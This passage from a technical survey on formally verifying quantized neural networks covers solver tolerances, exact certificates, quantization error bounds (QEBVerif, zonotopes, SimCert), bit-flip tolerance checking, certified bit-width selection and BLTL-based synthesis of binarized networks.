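Mistry and colleagues' clamping formula limits an 8-bit signed integer to the range from −128 to 127, but their worked examples mistakenly use −256 to 255. If the software followed the examples, its proofs would apply to a device with 9-bit outputs.

Using one definition of the network for both execution and proof would remove this kind of mismatch. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a framework for the proof assistant Lean. The paper lists operator conventions, preprocessing and accelerated code among the places where the executed network can differ from the analysed one.

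### Tolerances inside the solver

Even a perfect encoding is solved in floating point, by a solver that accepts small violations of constraints and treats values very close to an integer as integers. A large M magnifies these small errors. Suppose M is 1,000,000 and the solver accepts b = 0.00001 as zero. The constraint h ≤ g + Mb then allows h to be 10 more than g, so the first hidden neuron could output 13 for the input (10, 2) instead of 3. Interval analysis reduces this error because it allows a smaller M. At radius 4, an M of 8 is enough for this neuron, and the same tolerance then adds less than 0.0001.

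An error of this kind lets the solver consider computations the network cannot perform, so it can produce a false adversarial example but not a false proof of robustness. Running the network on the example exposes the mistake but does not settle whether the network is robust. Errors that exclude real computations are worse, because they can hide an adversarial example.

EQV's ε is a possible source of such errors. With an arbitrary scale factor, the value t can come close to a half without reaching it. If a neuron's sum takes a million different values in the region, the closest t will typically be about a millionth from a half. An ε larger than that distance would exclude a real computation, but a smaller one may be below the solver's tolerance. Huang and colleagues say that a suitable ε exists for each factor, which is true in exact arithmetic, but do not discuss tolerances. Such an error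 would change one neuron by one step and would seldom affect the class.

Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, measured how often a floating-point solver makes incorrect branch-and-bound decisions. They ran the open-source solver SCIP on 57 easy problems and 50 numerically difficult ones, then used exact arithmetic to recheck every decision to abandon or accept a branch. In the vast majority of cases, all decisions were correct. When errors occurred on the difficult problems, they typically affected fewer than ten branches.

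This is reassuring for ordinary optimization, where a slightly wrong answer is usually acceptable. But a robustness proof requires that every branch the solver abandons contain no solutions, and one mistake can hide an adversarial example. Some of Hoen and Gleixner's difficult problems have a large range of coefficients, which a large M also creates. Hoen and Gleixner did not test Gurobi, which all three network verifiers use.

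### Proofs that another program can check

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a version of SCIP that can solve mixed-integer linear programs exactly. It reads every coefficient as a fraction and uses floating point only where it can bound the error safely. It can also write a certificate, a file that records how each conclusion follows from earlier inequalities. A separate program can check the certificate, and one such checker has been formally verified. SCIP first simplifies the problem in a step called presolving, and the certificate covers only the simplified problem. A complete proof would need to justify presolving separately or turn it off.

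On a standard set of benchmark problems with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 instances, compared with 342 for SCIP's default mode, and was about ten times slower on average. EQV already leaves most images undecided on its largest network at radius 8, so a slowdown of that size would restrict certified proofs to smaller networks or radii.

Fixed-point networks are well suited to such a solver. Multiplying the rounding constraints of the first hidden neuron by 16 gives

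16y − 8 ≤ 9x₁ − 20x₂ ≤ 16y + 7.

Every number is now an integer, and the strict inequality and ε are gone. For the input (10, 2), the middle term is 50, and only y = 3 satisfies both sides. This form also helps a floating-point solver, because a wrong value of y now violates a constraint by at least 1. A similar form works for a device that rescales with an integer multiplier and a shift, but if the multiplier has around 30 bits, the coefficients are in the billions and the numerical difficulties may return.

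QVIP, EQV and the encoding by Mistry and colleagues all predate this version of SCIP, and no direct successor to EQV appears to have adopted that version. More recent papers that cite EQV address other questions. Zhang and colleagues study bit-flip attacks, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) concerns the error that quantization introduces.

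## Bounding the difference between a network and its quantized version

An exact solver has to account for every rounding step of the integer network, and EQV left most images undecided on its largest network at radius 8. An indirect method uses the margin argument introduced earlier to combine a proof about the real-valued network with a proven bound e on how much quantization can change any score. This method can use verifiers for real-valued networks, which are more mature.

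### The margin argument

Let y_g and y_i be the real-valued scores of the correct class g and any other class i, and let ŷ_g and ŷ_i be the quantized scores. If y_g − y_i is greater than 2e for every input in the region, then

ŷ_g − ŷ_i ≥ (y_g − e) − (y_i + e) = (y_g − y_i) − 2e > 0.

Class g therefore wins outright, and the rule for ties doesn't matter.

The small 6-bit network from earlier shows how the argument can succeed or fail. We compare it with the real-valued network that has the same weights but never rounds, measuring all values in steps of 1/16. At radius 4 around (10, 2), no value reaches the upper clamp, so rounding changes each hidden value by at most 0.5. The second output has weights 13/16 and 7/16, so its score changes by at most 0.5 × 20/16 = 0.625. The first output changes by less, so e is 0.625. In the real-valued network, the second score's smallest lead in the region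 is 1.336 steps, at the input (6, 0). This exceeds 2e = 1.25, so the quantized network is robust, provided that it doesn't round its final scores.

If it does round them, e rises to 1.125. The argument then requires a lead of 2.25 steps and fails, even though an earlier calculation showed that the network is robust in this region.

The argument fails because 2e allows the errors in the two scores to be as large as possible and in opposite directions. Both scores depend on the same hidden values, so most of the error cancels. The second score leads by (h₁ + 2h₂)/16 before the final rounding, so rounding the hidden values changes the lead by at most 0.5 × 3/16, or about 0.09. Rounding the two scores adds at most 1, for a total of 1.09, which is less than 1.336. Bounding the error in the lead, instead of in each score separately, therefore proves this case.

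### Propagating the difference

The simplest way to find e is to compute an interval for each network's output and subtract one interval from the other. This is very loose because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. QEBVerif instead computes an interval for the difference itself, layer by layer. If quantization changes a weight from w to w′ and the incoming value from x to x′, then

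w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x.

The first term passes on the difference from the previous layer, and the second adds the effect of changing the weight. QEBVerif sums these terms over all inputs, adds the change in the bias, and widens the result by half a step in each direction to allow for rounding.

It then compares the real neuron's ReLU with the quantized neuron's clamping. If neither function changes its input, the difference stays the same. Otherwise, the rule depends on where the two inputs can lie. A real neuron has three possible states (always active, always inactive, or either), and a quantized neuron has six because it can also clamp at an upper limit, so there are 18 combinations.

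Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a 4-bit network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Quantization changes the first hidden neuron's weights from 1.2 and −0.2 to 1.25 and −0.25, and the network rounds hidden values to multiples of 1/4. At radius 3 around the input (9, 6), there are only 49 inputs, so it is easy to compare the bounds with the true error:

| Method | Lowest difference | Highest difference |
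|---|---|---|
| Subtracting output intervals | −0.354 | 0.330 |
| Propagating the difference | −0.245 | 0.118 |
| Trying all 49 inputs | −0.152 | 0.002 |

Propagating the difference gives an e of 0.245, while the true maximum is 0.152. The rounding allowance accounts for much of the gap. Before ReLU, the first hidden neuron's difference interval is about 0.33 wide, and the allowance contributes 0.25 of that.

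### Symbolic bounds and the exact fallback

A more precise version of QEBVerif keeps formulas instead of numerical intervals. Suppose a real neuron computes 1.2x and its quantized version computes 1.25x, where x lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the intervals gives a difference between −1.2 and 1.25, while subtracting the formulas gives 0.05x, which lies between 0 and 0.05.

QEBVerif obtains such formulas from DeepPoly, an existing analysis for real-valued networks. DeepPoly bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the previous layer, then substitutes backwards until the bounds depend only on the network's inputs. Zhang and colleagues extend it to quantized neurons by adding or subtracting 0.5 to account for rounding and by enclosing the upper clamp between two straight lines.

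If the resulting interval is too wide to prove the required error bound ε, QEBVerif encodes both networks with a shared input and uses a MILP solver to search for an input on which their scores differ by at least ε. If none exists, the bound holds. QEBVerif can also add the difference intervals of the hidden neurons as constraints to narrow the search. This last stage makes the method complete, given enough time.

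### What QEBVerif settled

Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, quantized to 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits, with 8-bit inputs. The smallest was one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, and the others classified MNIST digits. For each MNIST network and bit width, they took 30 images at radius 3 and tried to prove error bounds of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, giving 150 tasks. The table gives the average width of the interval for the difference, with the number of tasks proved in brackets. The results in the first column come from subtracting output intervals, and those in the other columns come from the symbolic analysis without MILP.

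| Hidden layers | Subtraction, 8 bits | Symbolic, 4 bits | Symbolic, 8 bits | Symbolic, 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 7.95 (64) | 3.14 (88) | 1.02 (136) | 0.92 (139) |
| 2 × 100 | 24.58 (0) | 7.11 (49) | 2.14 (108) | 1.91 (112) |
| 3 × 100 | 55.42 (0) | 14.90 (1) | 3.48 (86) | 3.06 (92) |
| 2 × 512 | 32.43 (1) | 11.11 (35) | 2.39 (128) | 2.01 (131) |
| 4 × 1,024 | 226.1 (0) | 50.30 (1) | 6.20 (27) | 5.68 (31) |

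Depth loosened the bounds more than width did. The network with two layers of 512 neurons had tighter bounds than the one with three layers of 100, despite having almost seven times as many parameters. On the largest network, the symbolic analysis took about five minutes per task and proved at most 31 of 150. QEBVerif can analyse a network of 4,890 neurons, but the resulting bound is often too loose to be useful.

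The symbolic version was worse than plain subtraction on the 4-bit ACAS Xu network. At radius 3, its intervals were 145.7 wide on average, compared with 0.70 for subtraction. Zhang and colleagues explain that the large rounding allowances at 4 bits build up from layer to layer, while the clamping limits keep the quantized network's output interval small.

The experiment to measure what the MILP stage adds covered 2,700 tasks and left out the largest MNIST network and the two largest ACAS Xu radii. Each task had a one-hour limit, and the solver could use up to 24 threads.

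| Stages used | Tasks settled |
|---|---|
| Symbolic analysis only | 60.19% |
| Symbolic analysis, then MILP | 85.67% |
| The same, with difference intervals as extra constraints | 88.59% |

The first row counts only proofs, because the symbolic analysis cannot show that a bound is false. The extra constraints settled 79 more tasks overall, but they did not help on every task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the constraints sometimes interfere with Gurobi's search heuristics.

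In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues bound the error only for the class that the real-valued network predicts. The margin argument needs a bound for every class, so these percentages do not measure how often it would succeed. The general definition in their paper covers all the outputs, but checking it for ten classes means bounding ten scores instead of one.

Many of the error bounds are also large. The correct class must lead by more than 2 throughout the region when e = 1, and by more than 16 when e = 8. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with softmax, as is common, a lead of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the correct class, and a lead of 16 means about 9 million to 1. A proof that e is below 8 may therefore be of little use for robustness.

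### Splitting the exact problem across computers

The MILP contains both networks, so it is larger than a direct encoding of the quantized network alone. *Parallel Verification for delta-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this larger size by running the verification in parallel. Two networks are δ-equivalent over a region if their outputs never differ by more than δ, so δ corresponds to e.

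According to the SimCert paper, the baseline MILP solvers did not scale well, and the team built a two-tier framework that partitions the property and distributes the work over a computing cluster. The partition is simple. With ten classes, each score must stay within δ of its real-valued counterpart, which gives ten upper and ten lower bounds that separate machines can check independently. A counterexample to any bound disproves δ-equivalence, but a proof requires verifying all 20, so its success depends on the hardest one.

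### Zonotopes and rounding noise

Debbas, Goubault and Putot, in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, look for bounds that take less computation, with no exact method to fall back on. A zonotope is a set of points described by a centre plus fixed multiples of shared unknowns, called noise terms, each between −1 and 1. For example, let neuron a be 5 + 2ε₁ and neuron b be 6 + 2ε₁, where ε₁ is a noise term. Their intervals, 3 to 7 and 4 to 8, overlap, but b always exceeds a by exactly 1 because ε₁ has the same value in both formulas. Weighted sums of such formulas are exact, and only ReLU, rounding and clamping need approximation.

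If a neuron's value z never reaches a clamping limit, rounding changes it by at most half a step, so the analysis replaces the rounded value with z + 0.5ε, where ε is a new noise term. If z can reach a limit, the analysis encloses the whole staircase-shaped graph of the rounded and clamped value in the narrowest possible slanted strip, so that one noise term covers both operations. Treating them separately would add two noise terms per neuron and give looser bounds.

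For the first hidden neuron of the 6-bit network at radius 4, z lies between −4.125 and 7.875. The method gives

output = 0.69z + 1.25 + 1.59ε.

The corresponding formula for the real-valued neuron is 0.66z + 1.35 + 1.35ε. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the bend at zero, which the real-valued neuron also has, and rounding adds relatively little.

This matters because the method analyses each network with its own noise terms and then subtracts the results, so the uncertainty from the bend counts twice instead of cancelling. Debbas and colleagues tried giving the two networks the same noise terms for their inputs, but this hardly changed the average bound, perhaps because the noise terms added in the hidden layers remained separate.

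They also developed constrained zonotopes, which add inequalities such as "the output is at least 0 and at most 8". Their bounds are tighter than those of plain zonotopes, but require solving two linear programs for each output. If a linear program takes more than two seconds, the method uses the plain zonotope's bound instead.

The experiments covered ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, all around the same input point. The table compares the average width of the error interval with that of QEBVerif's symbolic analysis.

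| Radius | QEBVerif, symbolic | Constrained zonotope | Plain zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| 13 | 74.0 | 111.9 | 175.0 |
| 19 | 194.4 | 326.5 | 512.2 |
| 26 | 435.0 | 705.6 | 1,108.4 |

At the two smallest radii, constrained zonotopes gave bounds that were on average about 84% and 68% narrower than QEBVerif's. Much of this advantage came from the 6-bit networks. At radius 6, the average width for 6-bit networks was 5.1 with constrained zonotopes and 34.3 with QEBVerif, but for 10-bit networks QEBVerif's bounds were slightly tighter (2.8 versus 3.7). Plain zonotopes were nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif on average and gave tighter bounds at radii 3 and 6. Constrained zonotopes were more than four times faster than QEBVerif at radius 3 (94 versus 422 milliseconds) but slightly slower at radius 26.

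From radius 13 on, all three methods give bounds too wide for most purposes. At radius 19, the zonotope bounds vary by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the rounding step is 16 times smaller at 10 bits, so they mainly reflect the looseness of the approximation and carry almost no information about quantization. The comparison leaves out QEBVerif's MILP stage, which can prove tighter bounds but takes much longer.

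### Allowing rare differences

SimCert relaxes the requirement that the error bound hold for every input. Li and colleagues call two networks ε-γ similar over a region if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the inputs in that region. Although they call γ a confidence level, it doesn't measure how certain the result is.

SimCert starts by finding two linear functions of the input that enclose the difference between the networks. It then treats the input as random and bounds the probability that either function goes beyond ε. An earlier framework, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality for this step, which considers only the range of possible values. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes the variance into account. For a variable with variance σ² that never strays more than M from its mean, the probability of exceeding the mean by at least t is at most

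exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

The bound is smaller when the variance is low, and Li and colleagues expect low variance when a compressed network behaves much like the original.

In the paper's one-dimensional example, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the magnitude of the difference is at most 0.5 for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's guarantees at least 23.6%. Both guarantees are very conservative, because the upper function never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than −0.556, which is true for 77.8% of inputs. The inequalities are useful when there are hundreds of input dimensions, because the exact probability is then harder to calculate.

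On two MNIST networks with layers of 1,024 neurons, SimCert's certified radius at 99.99% coverage was 53% and 44% larger than PROVEN's. Li and colleagues also compared SimCert with a worst-case method on CIFAR-10 networks that had been pruned rather than quantized, with between 1% and 15% of their neurons removed. Accepting differences above ε on 0.01% of inputs increased the certified radius by 9% to 20%, a modest gain for giving up a guarantee about every input.

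A more serious limitation for quantized networks is that SimCert's formula for the difference includes changes to weights and biases, but not the rounding and clamping of neuron outputs. The certificate therefore covers a network with quantized weights that still computes in floating point. In QEBVerif's 4-bit example at radius 1, the largest error is 0.044 if only the weights are quantized and 0.067 if the neuron outputs are too, so a certificate for the first network could be wrong for the second.

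The margin argument also has a probabilistic version. If each of ten quantized scores stays within ε of its real-valued counterpart on 99.99% of inputs in a region, all ten do so on at least 99.9%. If the real-valued network also scores the correct class more than 2ε above every other class throughout the region, the quantized network chooses the correct class on at least 99.9% of inputs. This helps against random disturbances if the assumed distribution is realistic, but an attacker can search for inputs in the remaining 0.1%.

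### Compared with direct verification

Indirect verification can reuse the result that takes the most computation, which is the real-valued network's smallest lead in a region. Each quantized version then needs only its own error bound. An engineer comparing 6-, 8- and 10-bit versions can keep the same real-valued proof, while direct verification has to start again for each one.

Error bounds also preserve properties that don't involve classes. Suppose changing a student's gender never changes the real-valued network's prediction of their maths score by more than 15 points, and quantization changes each prediction by at most 1 point. Then changing the gender changes the quantized network's prediction by at most 17 points.

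The advantage depends on finding a small enough e with little computation. If the symbolic analysis fails and a MILP solver has to compare both networks exactly, checking the quantized network directly is likely to be easier. Zhang and colleagues themselves used a direct MILP method, similar to that of Mistry and colleagues, to check whether 4- and 8-bit versions of one MNIST network were robust.

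The indirect route is incomplete even when e is exact. It combines the largest error with the smallest lead, though the two may occur at different inputs. The route also requires the real-valued network to be robust. In the 6-bit experiment by Giacobbe and colleagues, 3.3% of the 244 images were robust only in the quantized network, so no error bound could have proved those cases. If quantized networks are more robust at large radii, as the uncertain results of Huang and colleagues suggest, the indirect route would miss more safe cases as the radius grows.

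The indirect route must still model the device's arithmetic, because e has to cover every rounding and clamping step. QEBVerif's bounds assume fixed-point numbers with a zero point of 0 and rounding to the nearest integer. A device that always rounds down can move a value by almost a full step, so its error bound must allow for more rounding error at every neuron. PyTorch's arbitrary scales and zero points would also require changes to the analysis.

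## Bit flips, bit widths and networks built to a specification

In the problems so far, the network was known and only its input varied. The network's bits can also be unknown, because a memory fault may change a stored weight, an engineer may still have to choose how many bits each layer gets, or the network may not have been built yet.

### When one stored weight changes

Memory cells can leak charge and corrupt neighboring bits, and an attacker can sometimes provoke such errors. In their 2025 paper on bit-flip attacks, Zhang and colleagues call a network tolerant for an input region and a number n if every input in the region keeps its class whenever any n or fewer bits of any one parameter flip.

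The damage depends on which bit flips. Processors store signed integers in two's complement, where the top bit of an 8-bit number counts as −128 and the others count as 64, 32 and so on down to 1. The weight 85 is stored as 01010101. Flipping its last bit gives 84, but flipping its top bit gives 11010101, which is −43, a change of 128 steps. The quantization software chooses the step size so that the parameter with the largest magnitude in the layer is stored as 127 or −127, so flipping the top bit moves a weight by slightly more than that magnitude. No single flip can move it further, but in a 32-bit floating-point network, one flip can turn 0.078125 into 1.25 × 2^124.

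In the paper's small 4-bit network, the effect of a bit flip depends on which bit is flipped. For the input (1, 1), the two hidden neurons output 0 and 1, and the final scores are 0 and −1/7, so the network chooses the first class. The weight behind the second score is stored as −1, or 1111 in binary. Flipping any of its lower three bits gives −2, −3 or −5, which lowers the second score and leaves the class unchanged. Flipping the top bit gives 7, which raises the second score to 1 and changes the class. Of the other seven weights, only one can change the class for this input through a single bit flip. It is stored as 0, and flipping its top bit gives −8, which lowers the first score to −8/7.

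A network with 50,000 8-bit parameters allows 400,000 single flips, and 8.1 million ways to flip up to four bits of one parameter. Checking a separate copy of the network for each would take far too long. BFAVerifier, a tool built by Zhang and colleagues, instead treats one parameter at a time as an unknown number within an interval. A single flip can change a parameter of 85 to any of seven other positive values, from 21 to 117, or to −43. BFAVerifier analyses the positive and negative values separately because an interval that contains zero gives much looser bounds.

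For each interval, BFAVerifier computes bounds on the class scores with an extension of DeepPoly, the analysis that QEBVerif also uses. DeepPoly normally multiplies an uncertain neuron value by a known weight. The extension also bounds the product when the weight is uncertain. If the bounds show that the correct class scores highest for every weight from 21 to 117, one calculation has proved that none of seven bit flips changes the classification. If the bounds are too loose to show this, BFAVerifier halves the interval and tries again, down to single values if necessary.

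Some harmless parameters still fail this test because the bounds are approximate. BFAVerifier passes them to a MILP solver, with a variable δ that is 0 or 1 for each possible flip. For the weight 85 and a single flip, the encoding is

w = 85 − 128δ₁ − 64δ₂ + 32δ₃ − 16δ₄ + 8δ₅ − 4δ₆ + 2δ₇ − δ₈.

Exactly one δ among the remaining parameters must equal 1, so the solver searches for a parameter, a flip and an input together. If it finds no combination that changes the class, the network is tolerant. This stage makes the method complete for ReLU networks. For networks with curved activation functions, BFAVerifier uses only the bounds.

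*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* had earlier given guarantees against changes to weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, these guarantees allow every weight in a layer to change by up to the same amount and cover one input at a time. That suits small rounding errors better than bit flips. To cover a flip of the top bit, the limit would have to exceed the layer's largest weight, and few networks could tolerate such a change in every weight at once.

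### How many networks tolerate a flip

Zhang and colleagues first compared the interval analysis with checking every flip separately. They used 28 MNIST networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons, but tested only a random sample of at most 200 parameters per layer. For the 8-bit networks, the interval analysis took 14.8 hours on a graphics processor instead of 488 hours, and it proved at least as many parameters safe.

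Checking all parameters is feasible only for smaller networks. On 12 networks with three or five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, BFAVerifier settled all 2,160 tasks. Many of the answers were counterexamples, although the paper describes the result as verifying the absence of attacks. In the published breakdown, which covers 8-bit networks, unperturbed images and a single flip, BFAVerifier proved tolerance in 51 of 120 cases and found that one flipped bit could change the class in the other 69. Size alone did not reliably predict tolerance, as the network with five layers of 30 neurons passed for all 20 images and the one with five layers of 50 failed for all 20.

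The largest networks that BFAVerifier could check in full within an hour per task had three or five layers of 100 neurons. The table combines the results for both sizes, with 20 images for each. The entries are the numbers of cases proved tolerant, shown to be vulnerable and left undecided.

| Radius | Flipped bits, at most | 4-bit networks | 8-bit networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 0 / 0 |
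| 0 | 4 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 39 / 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 39 / 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 39 / 1 / 0 | 37 / 3 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 32 / 0 / 8 | 25 / 1 / 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 / 2 / 16 | 19 / 3 / 18 |

The interval analysis took about 12 minutes per task at radius 0 and 34 minutes at the larger radii. One task at radius 2 took about 14 hours on a network with three layers of 512 neurons.

Zhang and colleagues observe that the 4-bit networks seem more tolerant of bit flips. Part of the reason may be that a 4-bit parameter has only 15 possible combinations of flips, while an 8-bit parameter has 162 combinations of up to four flips. The evidence for a general rule is thin, because it covers only two architectures and many cases at radius 4 are undecided.

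The results for aircraft collision avoidance were much worse. Zhang and colleagues quantized retrained versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks to 8 bits and selected 55 network-property pairs in which the property held before any bits were flipped. They tested each pair with limits of one, two and four flips, for a total of 165 tasks. BFAVerifier proved the property in 14 tasks, found counterexamples in 133 and ran out of time on 18.

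A failed check can still be useful because it narrows down the parameters that need protection. On the aircraft networks, the interval analysis proved between 98.0% and 99.9% of parameters safe, depending on the property. A designer could put only the rest in error-correcting memory. But the parameters not proved safe can differ between input regions, so the designer would have to combine the lists for every region that matters.

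The guarantee also assumes only one parameter changes. Allowing two would mean considering 1.25 billion pairs in a network with 50,000 parameters. The guarantee does not cover faults in neuron outputs, nor does it cover the rounding of those outputs, because these networks are only partially quantized.

### Choosing bit widths with a proof

If a quantized network fails its check, an engineer can add bits and try again, but the failed check doesn't show which layer needs them. *Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Quadapter, a tool that chooses a bit width for each layer so that a given property still holds after quantization.

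Quadapter starts with a real-valued network that has the property. Working backwards from the output, it computes for each hidden layer a safe set, a set of values from which the rest of the real-valued network always produces an acceptable output. It then quantizes the layers one at a time from first to last, fixing each layer at the fewest fractional bits that keep its values inside its safe set.

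Suppose a network has one hidden neuron, h = 0.6x, where x lies between 1 and 2, and the correct class leads by h − 0.55. The safe set is every h above 0.55. With one or two fractional bits, the weight 0.6 rounds to 0.5, so h can be as low as 0.5, which is outside the safe set. With three bits, the weight rounds to 0.625, so h is at least 0.625. One fractional bit is then enough for the last layer, because rounding 0.55 to 0.5 leaves a lead of at least 0.125.

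With hundreds of neurons, the exact safe set is too complicated to compute. Quadapter approximates it by taking DeepPoly's bounds for the layer and widening them all by the same factor χ. If a neuron's bounds are 2 and 6, half the distance between them is 2, so a χ of 0.5 moves each bound outwards by 1, to 1 and 7. A larger χ leaves more room for rounding, so Quadapter uses a value just below the smallest χ at which some point in the widened set leads outside the next layer's safe set. A MILP solver finds this limit. The approximation lies inside the true safe set, so the proof is valid, but Quadapter may use more bits than necessary or find no solution.

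Zhang and colleagues also tried a relaxed version that lets some neurons in each hidden layer, such as a quarter, leave the safe set. It still requires the final scores to satisfy the property, so the guarantee is the same. Each MNIST network had 250 tasks, from 50 images and five radii from 1 to 5. The bit widths are averages, listed from the first layer to the output layer.

| Hidden layers | Original accuracy | Strict: solved | Strict: bits | Strict: accuracy | Relaxed: solved | Relaxed: bits | Relaxed: accuracy |
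|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 97.79% | 250 | 6, 3 | 95.57% | 250 | 4, 4 | 96.59% |
| 2 × 100 | 97.63% | 248 | 8, 6, 3 | 94.11% | 249 | 5, 4, 4 | 96.35% |
| 3 × 100 | 97.39% | 175 | 11, 9, 6, 3 | 95.47% | 208 | 8, 5, 4, 4 | 96.08% |
| 2 × 512 | 98.17% | 228 | 8, 6, 3 | 94.48% | 227 | 4, 4, 4 | 96.97% |

The strict version took an average of 19 seconds per task on the smallest network and 20 minutes on the widest. Depth was the main obstacle, because the safe sets shrink as Quadapter works backwards. On the network with three hidden layers, they were too small for it to solve 75 of the tasks. The strict version minimizes the bits in each layer in turn, given the choices already made, so it does not find the fewest bits for the network as a whole, as the relaxed version's smaller widths show.

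These success rates apply to easy cases, because DeepPoly could already prove all 250 properties for the real-valued network. Each solution covers only one region around one image, and a different image may need different bit widths. The method does nothing to preserve accuracy elsewhere. On Fashion-MNIST, networks lost 9 to 13 percentage points of accuracy with the strict version and 1 to 6 with the relaxed version.

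A second experiment looked for one set of widths that works for several images. The property was that the network has no backdoor, meaning that no small patch of pixels at a given position should make it output a chosen class on 90% or more of images. Quadapter collects randomly chosen images until a statistical test accepts or rejects this claim, then looks for widths that satisfy the condition for all the images it has kept. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, it solved 49 of 50 tasks on the MNIST network with one hidden layer and 43 on the one with two. With patches of 5 by 5, it solved 44 and 26. The shared condition required more bits than robustness did. For the smaller patch, the first layer of the smaller network needed 12 bits on average, compared with 6 for robustness. The conclusion extends beyond a single region, but it is statistical and could be wrong.

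Like BFAVerifier, Quadapter covers only partially quantized networks.

### Checking and correcting after quantization

*CEG4N* (2022) uses counterexample-guided quantization, in which a search proposes bit widths and a verifier looks for an input on which the original and quantized networks choose different classes. If the verifier finds one, the next bit widths proposed must make the two networks agree on that input. The repeated checks are slow, and Zhang and colleagues cite a time of 20 minutes for networks with 100 neurons. They also note that the method preserves only the top class, not properties such as the absence of a backdoor.

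*ARQ* (2024) replaces the exact verifier with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. *ARQ* describes smoothing as the most scalable way to certify robustness, and uses it while choosing each layer's precision instead of only at the end. The drawback is that this gives a statistical certificate for a smoothed classifier rather than a proof about a single run of the network.

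A device can also run the quantized network unchanged and correct its answers. Suppose a verifier proves that the quantized and original networks never disagree when the quantized network's confidence is above some level. The device can then accept every answer above that level and run the original network for the rest. The combined system always agrees with the original, but it saves little computation if most answers fall below that level.

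### Building a binarized network from a property

Synthesis is the search for a network that has a given property. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks*, express the property in a temporal logic called BLTL. Temporal logics usually describe how a system changes over time, with operators such as "next", "until" and "always". In BLTL, each time step is one block of a binarized network.

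▷u is the output of passing the bits u through one block, and ▷²u is the output after two blocks. The formula ▷²u = ▷²v requires a two-block network to give the same output for u and v. The operator X, for "next", moves the statement one block along, so X(▷a = ▷b) requires the second block to give the same output for a and b.

Tao and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton, an abstract machine that reads the network one block at a time. Each state is a set of conditions that the remaining blocks must meet. For example, reading a first block f turns the condition ▷²u = ▷²v into ▷f(u) = ▷f(v), and reading a second block g turns that into g(f(u)) = g(f(v)), which is either true or false. They prove that the automaton accepts exactly the networks that satisfy the formula.

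In synthesis, f and g are unknown. The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, so the program explores one path at a time instead of building the whole automaton. At the end of a path, it uses the SMT solver Z3 to find block outputs that satisfy the conditions. Z3 represents each bit string as an integer and must give equal outputs for equal inputs to the same block.

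The solver returns a partial table for each block rather than weights, with entries such as "f maps both u and v to 1101". Ordinary training then fits each block to its table, and another round trains the whole network to classify the data. The solver's constraints do not ensure that a binarized block can reproduce its table, and some tables are impossible. For example, no single neuron can compute "exclusive or".

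Even the number of blocks can be unknown, but the search needs a point at which to give up. For a formula with c comparisons, at most k uses of ▷ in any one of them and p temporal operators, Tao and colleagues prove that the search never has to go beyond

2^((k+1)c+p) + 1

blocks. For ▷²u = ▷²v, this is 9. For 100 such comparisons, it is more than 10^90, so the limit guarantees that the search ends but has no practical use. In their main experiments, they instead fixed the architecture to match an existing network, which makes the method a form of repair.

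The networks were small. Three of them had between 32 and 82 hidden neurons and classified MNIST images of 100 black-and-white pixels. For each of 30 images and four Hamming distances, the specification required the network to give 100 sampled neighbours the same class as the original. After repair, the share of sampled perturbations that changed the class fell by an average of 43%, 22% and 17% on the three networks. Accuracy fell by 1.3, 2.6 and 4.8 percentage points.

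Another experiment tested fairness in predicting incomes from census data, as in the NPAQ experiments. The specification listed 200 to 1,000 pairs of people who differed only in sex or only in race, and required the same prediction for both people in each pair. The solver took 1.5 to 4 minutes. The share of test pairs given the same prediction rose from 89–96% to 98–100%, while accuracy fell from about 80% to about 75%.

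That accuracy makes the improvement hard to interpret. About three quarters of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a program that always predicts this is about 75% accurate and perfectly fair by this measure. The repaired networks may have become fairer mainly by making the same prediction for nearly everyone. The same concern applies to the four networks whose architecture the solver chose. They had 8 to 20 hidden neurons, were 74% to 75% accurate, and treated 95% to 99.7% of pairs alike.

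BLTL can express robustness over a whole region, but only by listing a condition for every input in it. At a Hamming distance of 4, the 100 samples cover about one in 41,000 of the images in the region. The final round of training can also undo what the solver established for those samples. The finished network therefore has no guarantee, even for the sampled inputs, until someone verifies it. The networks in these experiments are small enough for BDD4BNN to verify at short Hamming distances.

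## Whether exact verification can scale

Exact verifiers have settled robustness questions for multi-bit networks of roughly 2,000 neurons, while deployed networks can be thousands or millions of times larger. Verifying networks with integer arithmetic may be inherently harder than verifying real-valued ones, or researchers may have put less work into it.

### What the complexity results say

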